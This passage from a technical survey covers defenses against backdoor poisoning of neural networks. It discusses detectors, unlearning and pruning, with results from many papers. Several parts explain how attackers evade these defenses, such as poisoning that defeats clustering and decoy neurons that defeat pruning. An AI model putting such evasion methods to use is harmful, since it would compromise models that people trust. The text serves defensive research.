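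The elimination rate was also a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survived. Spectral Signatures missed about 18 of the 150 samples in the Dynamic attack, and the trigger still worked 72.4% of the time after retraining. It missed about 55 in the ISSBA attack, yet the trigger worked only 1.1% of the time after retraining.

None of the four detectors stopped the evasive attacks, which succeeded 76.5% and 97.5% of the time without a defense and 62.0% and 93.1% of the time against the most effective detector. The silhouette score, which measures how well the clean and poisoned groups separate, was between 0.26 and 0.47 for the ordinary attacks and about 0.1 for the evasive ones. The attacker in these tests controlled only some of the training data, so a defender cannot count on the two groups separating even when nobody has tampered with the training process.

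The evasion weakens considerably when the number of poisoned samples reaches about 1,000, or 2% of the training set, because the network then learns a strong signal for the trigger anyway. Using very few poisoned samples is not enough to avoid detection either, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poisoned samples in an ordinary Blended attack that used only 50. Strengthening the concealment also reduced the first evasive attack's success rate from 89.0% to as low as 56.5%.

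The poisoned and clean samples also still differed somewhat. When Qi and colleagues fitted the flat boundary that best divides the two groups, the groups had different distributions of distance from it. Fitting that boundary required knowing which samples were poisoned, which a defender doesn't know. Qi and colleagues say that attackers who control training have already made the groups indistinguishable, but they leave open whether attackers can do the same by poisoning the data alone.

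### Telling a trigger from a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no detector can work in general without assuming something about the data or the attack. SPECTRE draws on robust statistics, which can identify outliers because it assumes something about the clean data, for instance that they are roughly Gaussian. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images. Without one, a trigger is just one of many features that appear in some images and help to predict their label.

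To demonstrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared on a picture of something else. But the same dataset could have come from people who enjoy photographing their cats in hats. A detector that has only the images and labels must return the same answer in both cases, so it will either miss the attack or flag innocent photographs.

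Khaddaj and colleagues also give examples that need no attacker. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of a fish makes an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to images from other CIFAR-10 classes makes a network likely to label them deer. The tennis ball is the weaker example, because the new label is arguably correct. The hat example is enough to support the argument, but only against a detector that uses nothing except the data. With a record of who contributed each image, a detector could distinguish a single attacker from a thousand cat owners. The argument also doesn't rule out a detector whose assumption holds for most real attacks.

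The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues propose is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on examples with that feature when exactly $k$ of them are in its training set. The output here is the margin by which the network prefers the example's given label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more example:

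$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

The assumption is that a trigger present in $p$ training examples is stronger than every other feature present in $p$ examples, when strength is measured on random subsets that contain a fixed share of the data. A successful backdoor gives some reason to believe this. The network does badly on triggered images when its training set includes none of the $p$ triggered examples and well when it includes all of them, so the output must rise steeply somewhere in between. Also, if some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a more effective trigger.

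The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the detector estimates how much each training image affects the output on every other image. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each attack, and fitted a weight $w_{z,i}$ for the effect of including image $i$ on the output for image $z$. For a feature found in the set of images $\Phi$, with $n$ training images in all, the strength is then approximately

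$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in\Phi}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in\Phi}w_{z,i}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin\Phi}w_{z,i}\right).$$

This is how much the images in the set help each other on average, minus how much the rest help them on average. In the running example, each marked plane trains the network to call the other marked planes birds, while an ordinary picture contributes little to that. The detector searches for the set of images that reinforce one another most. Because an exact search would take too long, the detector starts from a thousand random sets at each of several sizes and improves each set by swapping images in and out. It then removes the 10% of images that appear most often in the resulting sets.

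The method worked on all eight attacks in the paper, which included patch and clean-label attacks. After retraining, the networks correctly classified 83 to 85% of triggered test images, compared with 11 to 76% before. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Khaddaj and colleagues also ran SPECTRE on six of the attacks. It raised accuracy on triggered images by less than ten percentage points in five of them and lowered it in the sixth. SPECTRE's near-perfect results in the tests by Qi and colleagues therefore do not hold for every network and amount of poison. A detector based on conflict with clean data did better than the new method on six of the eight attacks, so other assumptions can also work.

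In one experiment, the strongest-feature assumption failed at first. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, and the networks were trained on random halves of the data, each containing about 1,250 poisoned images. That was enough for them to learn the trigger, so one more example made almost no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. A poisoned image had only a 60.9% chance of ranking above a clean one, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised this to 99.3%. But Khaddaj and colleagues could notice the failure because they knew which images were poisoned.

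Most defenders also have far too few resources to train 100,000 networks. The detector would remove a tenth of the images even from a clean dataset, because every dataset has a strongest feature.

### Alarms on clean data and clean models

Qi and colleagues also ran the four latent-separation detectors on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Activation Clustering and SCAn removed nothing. SPECTRE removed 1.5% of the images, which reduced clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and Spectral Signatures removed 15%, which reduced it by 1.1 points. SPECTRE removes images only from the class it rates most suspicious, so that class lost 750 of its 5,000 images.

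CIFAR-10 is a fairly easy test of false alarms, since its classes are equal in size and none is an obvious mixture. Real classes can be less uniform. For example, SCAn gave raised scores to people with both baby and adult photographs. Some classes are also easier to recognise than others. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) point out in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* that these easier classes can, without a backdoor, reach the extreme scores that many model detectors treat as signs of one, while the target class of a subtle backdoor may not.

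Tang and colleagues found both errors when they tested Neural Cleanse on 1,376 traffic-sign networks with source-specific backdoors. Neural Cleanse is a trigger-inversion method that flags any class with an unusually small pattern. It flagged 89 of the 1,376 target classes (6.5%) and 3,096 of the 57,792 clean classes (5.4%), so a flagged class was hardly more likely to be a target than one picked at random.

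Some of these patterns work as triggers in unpoisoned networks. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 natural backdoors in 56 ordinary models they had downloaded, with at least one in every model. One, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels covering less than 1% of the picture, made an ImageNet network assign 93.82% of 50,000 validation images to a single class. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed a sentiment classifier's prediction on 90% of the test samples. Tao and colleagues attribute such backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and to a lesser extent to the architecture and training procedure.

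An alarm about a natural backdoor misleads an owner who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the data, since there may be no poisoned samples to remove. It is still correct as a warning that somebody could exploit the model. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors, so they would often have missed this danger.

### Measuring the separation differently

Several recent methods are still based on the assumption that a backdoor leaves a distinct trace, but look for it elsewhere. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares training samples by their influence on the model's parameters instead of by their representations, which raised the silhouette score by 122% on average. The same increase would raise the score of the second evasive attack in Qi and colleagues' comparison from 0.09 to about 0.19, still below the ordinary attacks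 there. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks an input through the network layer by layer, because an attacker can make the input's distances from clean samples so close to normal that many existing defenses miss the difference.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, replace distance with a measure of how strongly one representation competes with another. Let $v_b$ and $v_k$ be representations of classes $b$ and $k$ at a middle layer, and let $f_c$ be the part of the network after that layer. The relative competition score is the smallest share of $v_k$ in a mixture that makes the network choose class $k$:

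$$\mathrm{RCS}_{b\to k}=\min\{\beta : f_c\big((1-\beta)v_b+\beta v_k\big)=k\}.$$

If $b$ is "bird" and $k$ is "plane", a high score means that the mixture must be mostly plane before the network stops classifying it as "bird". In a clean network, the average scores for two classes were 0.44 and 0.52. An ordinary patch attack raised the target class's average to 0.65, while one of the evasive attacks lowered it to 0.35. BARBIE therefore checks for both unusually high and unusually low scores. The low score suggests that the evasive attack did keep its trigger from dominating.

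The method needs no images, because it constructs representations for each class by searching for activations that produce that label. It needs some clean networks to establish the normal range of scores. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it detected at least 99.6% of the networks backdoored by either evasive attack and wrongly flagged between 0.29% and 3.65% of clean ones, depending on the dataset. But it only classifies whole models, so it can't identify which samples to delete from a poisoned dataset.

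BARBIE did much worse in an outside test. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, which introduces a competing detector, ran it on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks. BARBIE caught 87.85% of the backdoored networks but also flagged 59.05% of the clean ones, possibly because the clean networks had trained from different random starting points and varied more than those in the original tests. At these rates, if one downloaded model in ten had a backdoor, only about 14% of the models BARBIE flagged would be backdoored.

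## Other signs that a sample is poisoned: learning speed, stability and conflict with clean data

Defenders can detect poisoned samples without relying on latent separability, the tendency of poisoned and clean samples to separate in representation space. They can check how fast the network learns a sample, whether the network's prediction stays the same when the picture is changed, and whether the sample conflicts with data known to be clean. Each of these signs misses some attacks, and several miss Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs only 25 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10.

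### Samples that the network learns too quickly

A network has to find what thousands of different-looking birds have in common to classify them as birds, but it only has to find the mark to classify the marked planes as birds. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) compared how quickly a network learns poisoned and clean samples. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss, which is low when the network gives a sample's label a high probability. In six of the nine, the average loss on poisoned samples was close to zero after two passes over the data, while the loss on clean samples fell much more gradually.

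Deleting the samples with the lowest loss is not enough, because some poisoned samples lag behind and many clean ones catch up. After 20 passes under a BadNets attack, only 26% of the lowest-loss 1% were poisoned. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) widens the gap by preventing the clean samples from catching up. With $\ell$ the loss on a sample and $\gamma$ a threshold, the first 20 passes minimise the average of

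$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell .$$

When a sample's loss is above $\gamma$, training lowers it as usual. When the loss is below $\gamma$, the sign flips and training raises it again. This keeps the loss on clean samples near $\gamma$, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5, equivalent to a probability of about 61% for the given label. The loss on poisoned samples falls so fast that it drops below $\gamma$ anyway. With this change, every sample in the lowest-loss 1% was poisoned.

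ABL sets those 500 pictures aside, trains for another 60 passes on the full dataset to recover accuracy, and spends the last 20 passes minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell].$$

The minus sign turns gradient descent into gradient ascent on the isolated pictures, so the network becomes worse at giving them the attacker's label. The other 4,500 poisoned pictures are still in the training data, but they carry the same trigger, so unlearning it on the 500 isolated pictures weakens its effect on all of them.

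Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%. Clean accuracy was 84.76%, slightly above the 83.55% of the undefended networks, but only the defended networks were trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, which usually improves accuracy. ABL also worked when much more of the data was poisoned than it isolates. With half the dataset poisoned, BadNets succeeded 5% of the time and three other attacks 16 to 27% of the time. With 70% poisoned, two of the four attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time, though people are unlikely to want to train on such a dataset.

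Li and colleagues argue that fast learning is a weakness no attacker can avoid, because a trigger that is hard to learn makes a poor backdoor. But in their own measurements, models learned some triggers more slowly, including a faint wave pattern laid over the whole picture. The loss also falls more slowly when there are fewer poisoned samples.

An attacker can slow it further by making the trigger an unreliable clue. In the evasive attacks from the last section, some pictures with the trigger keep their true labels, so the network cannot classify all of them correctly from the trigger alone. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested ABL against both attacks on CIFAR-10, and each still succeeded at least 95% of the time. ABL also has trouble when few pictures are poisoned. If the attacker has poisoned 150 pictures, at least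 350 of the 500 that ABL isolates must be clean, so the unlearning step is applied mostly to clean pictures.

A backdoor can evidently be strong without being quick to learn. In Narcissus, the trigger and the natural features point to the same class, so there is no separate, easier task for the model to finish early. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used ABL's early-loss test as a detector and found none of the 25 poisoned pictures, although the backdoor worked on 99.7% of triggered test pictures.

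*FLARE* (2024) makes the same criticism of the leading methods for cleaning datasets, that they depend on the trigger being simpler to learn than natural features. FLARE instead collects abnormal activations from every hidden layer and searches for the subspace in which the entire dataset divides best into two clusters. Because it does not search class by class, it can handle attacks without a single target class. Its tests covered 22 attacks, including some that send each class to a different wrong label. FLARE still relies on clustering, so it works only if poisoned samples produce unusual activations in some layer.

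### Predictions that survive changes to the picture

If a mark alone makes the network answer "bird", the rest of the picture hardly affects the answer. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests for this by blending the suspect picture with each of 100 random clean pictures. An unmarked bird blended with a frog, a truck or a ship no longer looks much like a bird, and the network's answers become uncertain, but if the suspect picture is a marked plane, the network still confidently answers "bird" for most of the blends.

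STRIP measures this with entropy, which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads it evenly. If $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for the $n$-th blend, the score is

$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

and a low score is suspicious. The formula does not quite match the idea behind it. It averages the uncertainty within each prediction and never compares the predictions with each other, so a network that answered "frog", "truck" and "ship" with full confidence would get the same low score as one that always answered "bird". In practice the blends of clean pictures were ambiguous enough for this not to matter much.

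The defender sets the threshold using only clean pictures, by fitting a bell curve to their scores and finding the point below which 1% fall. On CIFAR-10, the clean scores averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold was 0.28, and STRIP caught every picture with the small patch used in the test. On handwritten digits with a small square in the corner, it missed 1.85%. Ten blends were enough for a traffic-sign network, where a check took about 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

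Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a source-specific trigger can defeat the method. If the trigger works only on planes, blending in a frog may remove enough of the plane to stop the trigger from working. Faint triggers are also a risk. A Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image at 30% strength caused no detection errors in their test, but the lowest clean score, 0.0035, was only slightly above the highest triggered score, 0.0024.

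Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, change the picture by brightening it. They multiply every pixel by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cut off anything above the maximum brightness, and count how often the label stays the same. With $C(x)$ the predicted label and $S$ the set of multipliers, the score is

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbb{1}\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\}.$$

Multiplying pixel values by 11 raises any value above 9% of the maximum to the maximum, so most of a bird turns white. A black-and-white patch does not change, because black is zero and white is already at the maximum. SCALE-UP also detects warps, which this does not explain. Guo and colleagues prove that the label persists in a simplified kernel model as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks poison far fewer samples, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

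Guo and colleagues report the probability that a detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP scored 0.918 against WaNet, compared with 0.475 for STRIP. Against ISSBA, which uses image-specific triggers, SCALE-UP scored 0.945 and STRIP 0.498. SCALE-UP also requires less than STRIP, since it works from predicted labels and can run without clean images. Using 100 clean images per class to correct for classes whose images naturally keep their predicted label when brightened raised SCALE-UP's average over six attacks only from 0.928 to 0.933.

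An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can defeat it. Guo and colleagues added a term to the training loss that trains the network to ignore the trigger in brightened pictures, and the score fell to 0.467. However, a little random noise in the input then stopped the backdoor from working most of the time. Their attacker controlled the training, but the added term amounts to training on brightened, triggered pictures with correct labels, which someone who only supplies data could also contribute.

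Both methods were designed to decide whether to trust each new picture sent to a model already in use. But they need only a picture and a network, so the owner of a suspect training set can also use them by training a network on the data and then testing the same data on that network. The owner does not need immediate results and can delete the flagged pictures before training the final model.

Qi and colleagues ran STRIP on CIFAR-10 in this way. It detected all the BadNets samples but only 14.0% of the Blended ones, 4.3% of the WaNet ones and less than 1% of those from either evasive attack, and it discarded about a tenth of the clean images. Even the BadNets result depends on the set-up. When 5% of the dataset was poisoned, Pan and colleagues detected only 25.4% of the BadNets samples with STRIP.

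### Making the network forget everything except the trigger

As the example of cats in computer-generated hats showed, a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature using images and labels alone. A clean reserve set helps by giving the defender a sample of normal data. If hats are normal for cats, some of the cats in the reserve set should be wearing them. But a small reserve set will lack many rare but innocent features, so this check does not settle every case.

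Qi and colleagues use the reserve set to spoil the normal task. Their method, confusion training, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset in the usual way, backdoor included.
2. Continue training on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect dataset with its given labels. The other comes from the reserve set with random wrong labels, drawn afresh each time, and has a much larger weight.
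3. Flag every suspect sample that the network still assigns to its given label.

With $\lambda$ setting the weights, the loss at each step is

$$\ell_{\text{ct}}=\frac{\ell(\text{suspect batch})+(\lambda-1)\,\ell(\text{mislabelled reserve batch})}{\lambda}.$$

A short calculation shows why clean birds stop fitting. Suppose birds are equally common in both batches and the network cannot tell suspect birds from reserve birds. A share $1/\lambda$ of the weight then pulls towards "bird", and the rest is spread over the nine other classes. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match that mixture:

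$$p(\text{bird})=\frac1\lambda,\qquad p(\text{each other class})=\frac{\lambda-1}{9\lambda}.$$

Once $\lambda$ exceeds 10, "bird" is the least likely answer for a bird.

The marked planes avoid this confusion because no reserve picture has the mark. Every training picture with the mark is labeled "bird", so no example contradicts that label. The confusion even helps the backdoor, since the trigger normally has to outweigh the plane's own features. After the network has trained on reserve planes with every label except "plane", those features no longer indicate the right class, and the mark determines the label almost alone.

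The calculation fails if the network can memorise individual pictures. If the wrong labels were fixed, the network could learn the reserve pictures one by one and still classify the suspect birds correctly, so the labels change at every step. Qi and colleagues also repeat the procedure several times. Each time, they drop the suspect samples with the highest loss, which raises the poisoned share of those that remain.

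With a reserve set of 2,000 pictures, confusion training removed at least 96% of the poisoned samples in each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, including both evasive ones, and discarded at most 3.5% of the clean samples. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million pictures, confusion training found at least 99.5% of the poisoned samples in three attacks and discarded only 0.1% of the clean ones.

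Cutting the reserve set to 250 pictures raised the sacrifice rate to as much as 21.4%, presumably because the network could more easily tell so few pictures apart from the rest, but accuracy after retraining stayed above 91%. Two of the four network architectures tested gave unstable results and often failed.

The method works only if the model can still learn the trigger after the normal task has gone. This condition holds less well for triggers that depend on the content of the picture. The elimination rate fell to 86.6% when each class had its own wrong target, and to 83.6% when the trigger was a rotation of the picture. The condition fails for Narcissus, because scrambling the labels of clean birds also keeps the model from learning the attack's bird-like trigger. In Pan and colleagues' test, confusion training found none of the 25 poisoned pictures.

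### Pushing the same loss in opposite directions

ASSET, the method of Pan and colleagues, did find most of them. It trains a separate detector network with two opposing goals, to make some loss $L$ low on the reserve set $D_b$ and high on the suspect dataset $D$:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x\in D_b}L\big(f_\theta(x)\big)-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}L\big(f_\theta(x)\big).$$

Clean suspect pictures resemble the reserve pictures, so the two goals roughly cancel for them. Poisoned pictures have no counterpart in the reserve set, so only the second goal affects them and they end up with a high loss. One choice of $L$ is the variance of the network's class scores, which requires no labels. With this choice, the defender does not have to label the reserve set, and ASSET can search the unlabelled collections that many modern systems use for their first stage of training.

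This simple version fails when poison is rare. With 25 poisoned pictures among 50,000, only about one in sixteen batches of 128 contains a poisoned picture, and the clean pictures dominate almost every step. It also fails when the backdoor takes many passes to learn, because by then the detector has memorised the whole suspect dataset and gives all of it a high loss.

Pan and colleagues therefore filter each suspect batch before using it. They run the batch and some reserve pictures through a network trained on the poisoned data, then train a very small classifier on that network's outputs to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can't separate clean pictures, which look the same in both groups, so the pictures it most confidently places in the suspect group are disproportionately poisoned. They use only those pictures for the second goal. The filter can miss a lot of poison and still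 be useful, as long as much of what it selects is poisoned.

ASSET sets its final threshold without needing an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. It ignores the half of the dataset with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the other half, and flags everything far outside the curve. This assumes only that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the data.

With 1,000 reserve pictures, ASSET found 23 of the 25 Narcissus samples (92%) and wrongly flagged 0.34% of the clean pictures. The best of the seven other detectors found 12% of the Narcissus samples. After retraining, the Narcissus attack succeeded 9.68% of the time. Against BadNets and Blended, ASSET left at most 17 poisoned pictures in the data, whether the attacker had inserted 25 or 25,000. Confusion training did well when few pictures were poisoned but missed all 25,000 in both attacks.

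An attacker who knows ASSET's reserve set and its detector's architecture can weaken it considerably. When Pan and colleagues let such an attacker adjust each poisoned picture to lower its loss, ASSET found 60.6% of the BadNets samples, and the attack succeeded 58.3% of the time after retraining. Detection was barely worse when the attacker had to guess the architecture. A defender can keep the architecture secret, but a defense that depends on secrecy gives less assurance.

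### Groups that do not help each other

Conflict with clean data can also be visible without a reserve set. A network trained on ordinary planes and birds gets no better at calling marked planes birds, and marked planes teach it nothing about real birds. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, turn this into a definition. Train on a random fraction $\alpha$ of some pool of data and measure the average error on a set $S$. Write $\epsilon(S;\alpha)$ for the error when the pool is $S$ alone, and $\epsilon(S\mid T;\alpha)$ when it is $S$ and $T$ together. Then $T$ is incompatible with $S$ if

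$$\epsilon(S;\alpha)\le\epsilon(S\mid T;\alpha),$$

that is, if adding $T$ to the pool does not help with $S$.

Jin and colleagues prove that the smallest subset with the lowest possible error on itself is either all clean or all poisoned, provided that the clean and poisoned data, and all their subsets, are incompatible in both directions. This holds because removing incompatible data from a mixed subset never increases the error. Checking every subset is impossible, so their algorithm trains on a random part of the data, keeps the samples with the lowest loss, and repeats, keeping fewer samples each time. It sets the final group aside and starts again on the rest until it has divided the whole dataset.

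The algorithm then trains a network on each group, and that network votes for every group on which it gets more than half the labels right. Larger groups have more votes, and the algorithm keeps a group that receives more than half of all votes. A network trained on clean data classifies marked planes as "plane", so it votes against a group of marked planes labelled "bird". The vote works only if most of the data are clean.

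The method reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 test scenarios, with a loss of about two percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The tests included a clean-label attack, but that attack makes the images' natural features harder to use. Narcissus should be harder for the method to handle, because training on clean bird images probably helps a model classify Narcissus's poisoned bird images, so the two groups would not be incompatible.

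### Finding clean data in a suspect pool

Confusion training and ASSET both require clean data, but a defender may have only the suspect dataset to draw from. Pan and colleagues took their clean images from CIFAR-10's test set, which they knew to be clean. A defender who draws 1,000 images from a dataset with 5% poison will get about 50 poisoned ones. Confusion training would give those images random labels with a large weight, and the network would unlearn the trigger it was supposed to reveal.

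*Meta-Sift*, the method in *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), avoids the circularity by looking for a small subset that is safe to trust, instead of separating all the clean samples from the poisoned ones. It relies on the observation that a network trained only on clean data has a high loss on poisoned samples. It can leave out anything doubtful, including most of the clean data. In two passes over the dataset, which take minutes, it selects about 5% of the samples as clean, or 2,500 pictures in CIFAR-10. Existing defenses worked as well with these samples as with randomly chosen clean data, and sometimes better.

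That makes reserve-set methods usable on data from untrusted sources, but it still relies on an assumption, namely that a clean network has a high loss on poisoned samples. This holds for a plane labelled "bird", but less clearly for a Narcissus picture, which is correctly labelled.

### Delete, relabel or unlearn

Once a detector has flagged samples, the simplest response is to delete them and retrain. The defender can then use any network for the final model. Qi and colleagues cleaned ImageNet with a small network, then used the cleaned data to train a network more than ten times larger, which reached about 80% accuracy with no working backdoor. But deletion only works if the detector finds nearly all the poison. Pan and colleagues found that about 30 leftover samples could still produce an attack success rate above 30%, although the 57 marked planes that Spectral Signatures missed were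 not enough to do so.

Li and colleagues compared the options on a BadNets attack that poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, using ABL to isolate either 1% or 20% of the data. The table shows the attack success rate after each option.

| Treatment of the isolated samples | 1% isolated | 20% isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them and retrain from scratch | 100% | 11.21% |
| Delete them and continue training the same network | 100% | 99.12% |
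| Shuffle their labels and train on everything | 99.98% | 30.23% |
| Relabel them with a network trained on the rest, then train on everything | 100% | 21.26% |
| Unlearn them by gradient ascent | 3.04% | 3.04% |

The identical figures in the last row suggest that the paper repeats one experiment there. The first column is more informative. With 4,500 poisoned pictures still in the data, deletion and relabelling had little effect, while unlearning removed most of the backdoor. Relabelling is also limited against clean-label attacks, where the labels are already correct.

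Deletion thus requires a detector that misses very few poisoned samples, whereas unlearning requires one that rarely flags clean samples. Deleting a clean picture by mistake only removes one training example, but gradient ascent on it trains the network to misclassify similar pictures. Pan and colleagues added unlearning to ASSET and tested it against the well-informed attacker. The success rate of BadNets fell from 58.3% to 3.21%, while clean accuracy dropped by about five points. In a clean-label attack where ASSET had wrongly flagged 37.3% of the clean pictures, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 71.2%.

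Part of the damage occurs because the loss on a sample can grow without limit, so ascent has no natural stopping point. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) applies ascent to a flagged sample only while the network still predicts the sample's given label. For a marked plane labeled "bird", ascent stops as soon as the network no longer predicts "bird".

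## Pruning: removing the neurons that carry the backdoor

Someone who downloads a finished model has no training set to filter, but does have the weights, which contain the backdoor. Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. It relies on the localization assumption that a small set of neurons carries the backdoor and that the model hardly needs those neurons for clean inputs. If so, removing them stops the trigger from working and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. In a convolutional network, each filter slides over the image and produces a map of activations called a channel. Pruning a neuron in such a network usually means removing a whole filter and its channel.

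Some backdoors depend on only a few neurons. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, backdoored a small four-layer network for handwritten digits and then removed two neurons from its second layer. The attack success rate fell to 0.43%, and clean accuracy was 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from a later layer of the same network worked less well, with 4.42% attack success and 92.48% clean accuracy, so the defender has to find the right neurons to remove.

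The assumption does not depend on latent separability. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, examined 12 common attacks, including some that hide poisoned samples among clean ones in representation space, and found that these attacks still create prominent backdoor neurons. Pruning may therefore work against attacks that evade the clustering methods. The methods below differ mainly in how they identify the neurons to remove.

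### Neurons that clean inputs leave idle

A network that learns a backdoor without getting worse at its normal task must have had spare capacity. Gu and colleagues had noticed that triggered pictures activate neurons that stay inactive on clean ones. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses this observation as the basis for a defense. The defender runs clean validation inputs through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls below a chosen threshold.

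Liu and colleagues tested this on a face recogniser with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, a spoken-digit recogniser with a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it note. Pruning went through three phases. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them had no effect. The next ones responded only to the trigger, and attack success dropped sharply. After that, pruning removed neurons that respond to clean inputs, and accuracy began to fall. When the defender stopped at an accuracy loss of 4%, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

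The sharp drop came only after pruning had removed 68 to 82% of the layer's neurons. Inactivity is therefore a crude criterion for pruning, and most of the neurons it removes may be unrelated to the backdoor.

It is also easy to defeat for an attacker who controls training. Liu and colleagues designed such an attack themselves:

1. Train a clean network and prune its idle neurons.
2. Train the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to share neurons with the normal task. If the network is too small to learn both, restore a neuron and try again.
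3. Put the other pruned neurons back, with their biases lowered so that they stay silent on clean inputs.

The restored neurons are decoys. A defender who prunes by inactivity removes them first, and can then remove the backdoor only by also removing neurons that the normal task needs. In the face recogniser, the backdoor survived until pruning had reduced clean accuracy to below 23%. In the speech recogniser, reducing attack success to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

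Liu and colleagues therefore added a second step, fine-tuning, which continues training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary backdoor because a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input receives no gradient, so its weights don't change. Pruning removes those neurons. If the attacker has moved the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs do use, fine-tuning changes them. The table shows the attack success rates.

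| Task and attack | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, attack with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, attack with decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, attack with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

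The combination never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. For the ordinary attacks, clean accuracy stayed at 97.8% on faces, fell from 99.0% to 98.8% on speech and rose from 84.9% to 87.3% on traffic signs. The remaining attack success rates for traffic signs overstate how well the backdoor still works, because that attack has no target class and any wrong answer on a triggered sign counts as a success.

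Liu and colleagues do not claim that their defense is guaranteed to remove the backdoor, because an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning converges to a nearby solution that still contains it.

### Neurons that a small change can set off

Average activation shows how often a neuron fires on clean inputs, but not how it affects the output when it fires. An idle neuron may be useless, or it may carry the backdoor that makes the network classify a plane as a bird. Wu and Wang therefore test a neuron's potential effect by slightly adjusting its weights and bias and observing the network's predictions.

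In the running example, a neuron that detects the mark on the planes might have weighted inputs that add up to 0.8 on a clean picture and a bias of −1.0, for a total of −0.2. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron does not fire. If the weights increase by 40% and the bias shrinks by 40%, the total becomes 1.12 − 0.6 = 0.52, and the neuron fires even though the picture has no mark.

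Wu and Wang changed every neuron at once, choosing the changes that most increased the loss on clean pictures. They compared one clean network with two backdoored ones. For the same size of change, the backdoored networks made more mistakes, and in most of them the network assigned the picture to the attacker's target class. A defender can therefore produce the backdoor behavior without knowing the trigger.

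Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) searches for the neurons responsible. It gives each neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its incoming weights, and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on the clean reserve set, $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's mask value. The inner maximisation approximates the most damaging changes $\delta$ to the weights and $\xi$ to the biases, none larger than $\epsilon$. The outer minimisation adjusts the masks to keep the network accurate both with and without those changes. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more priority to accuracy under the changes.

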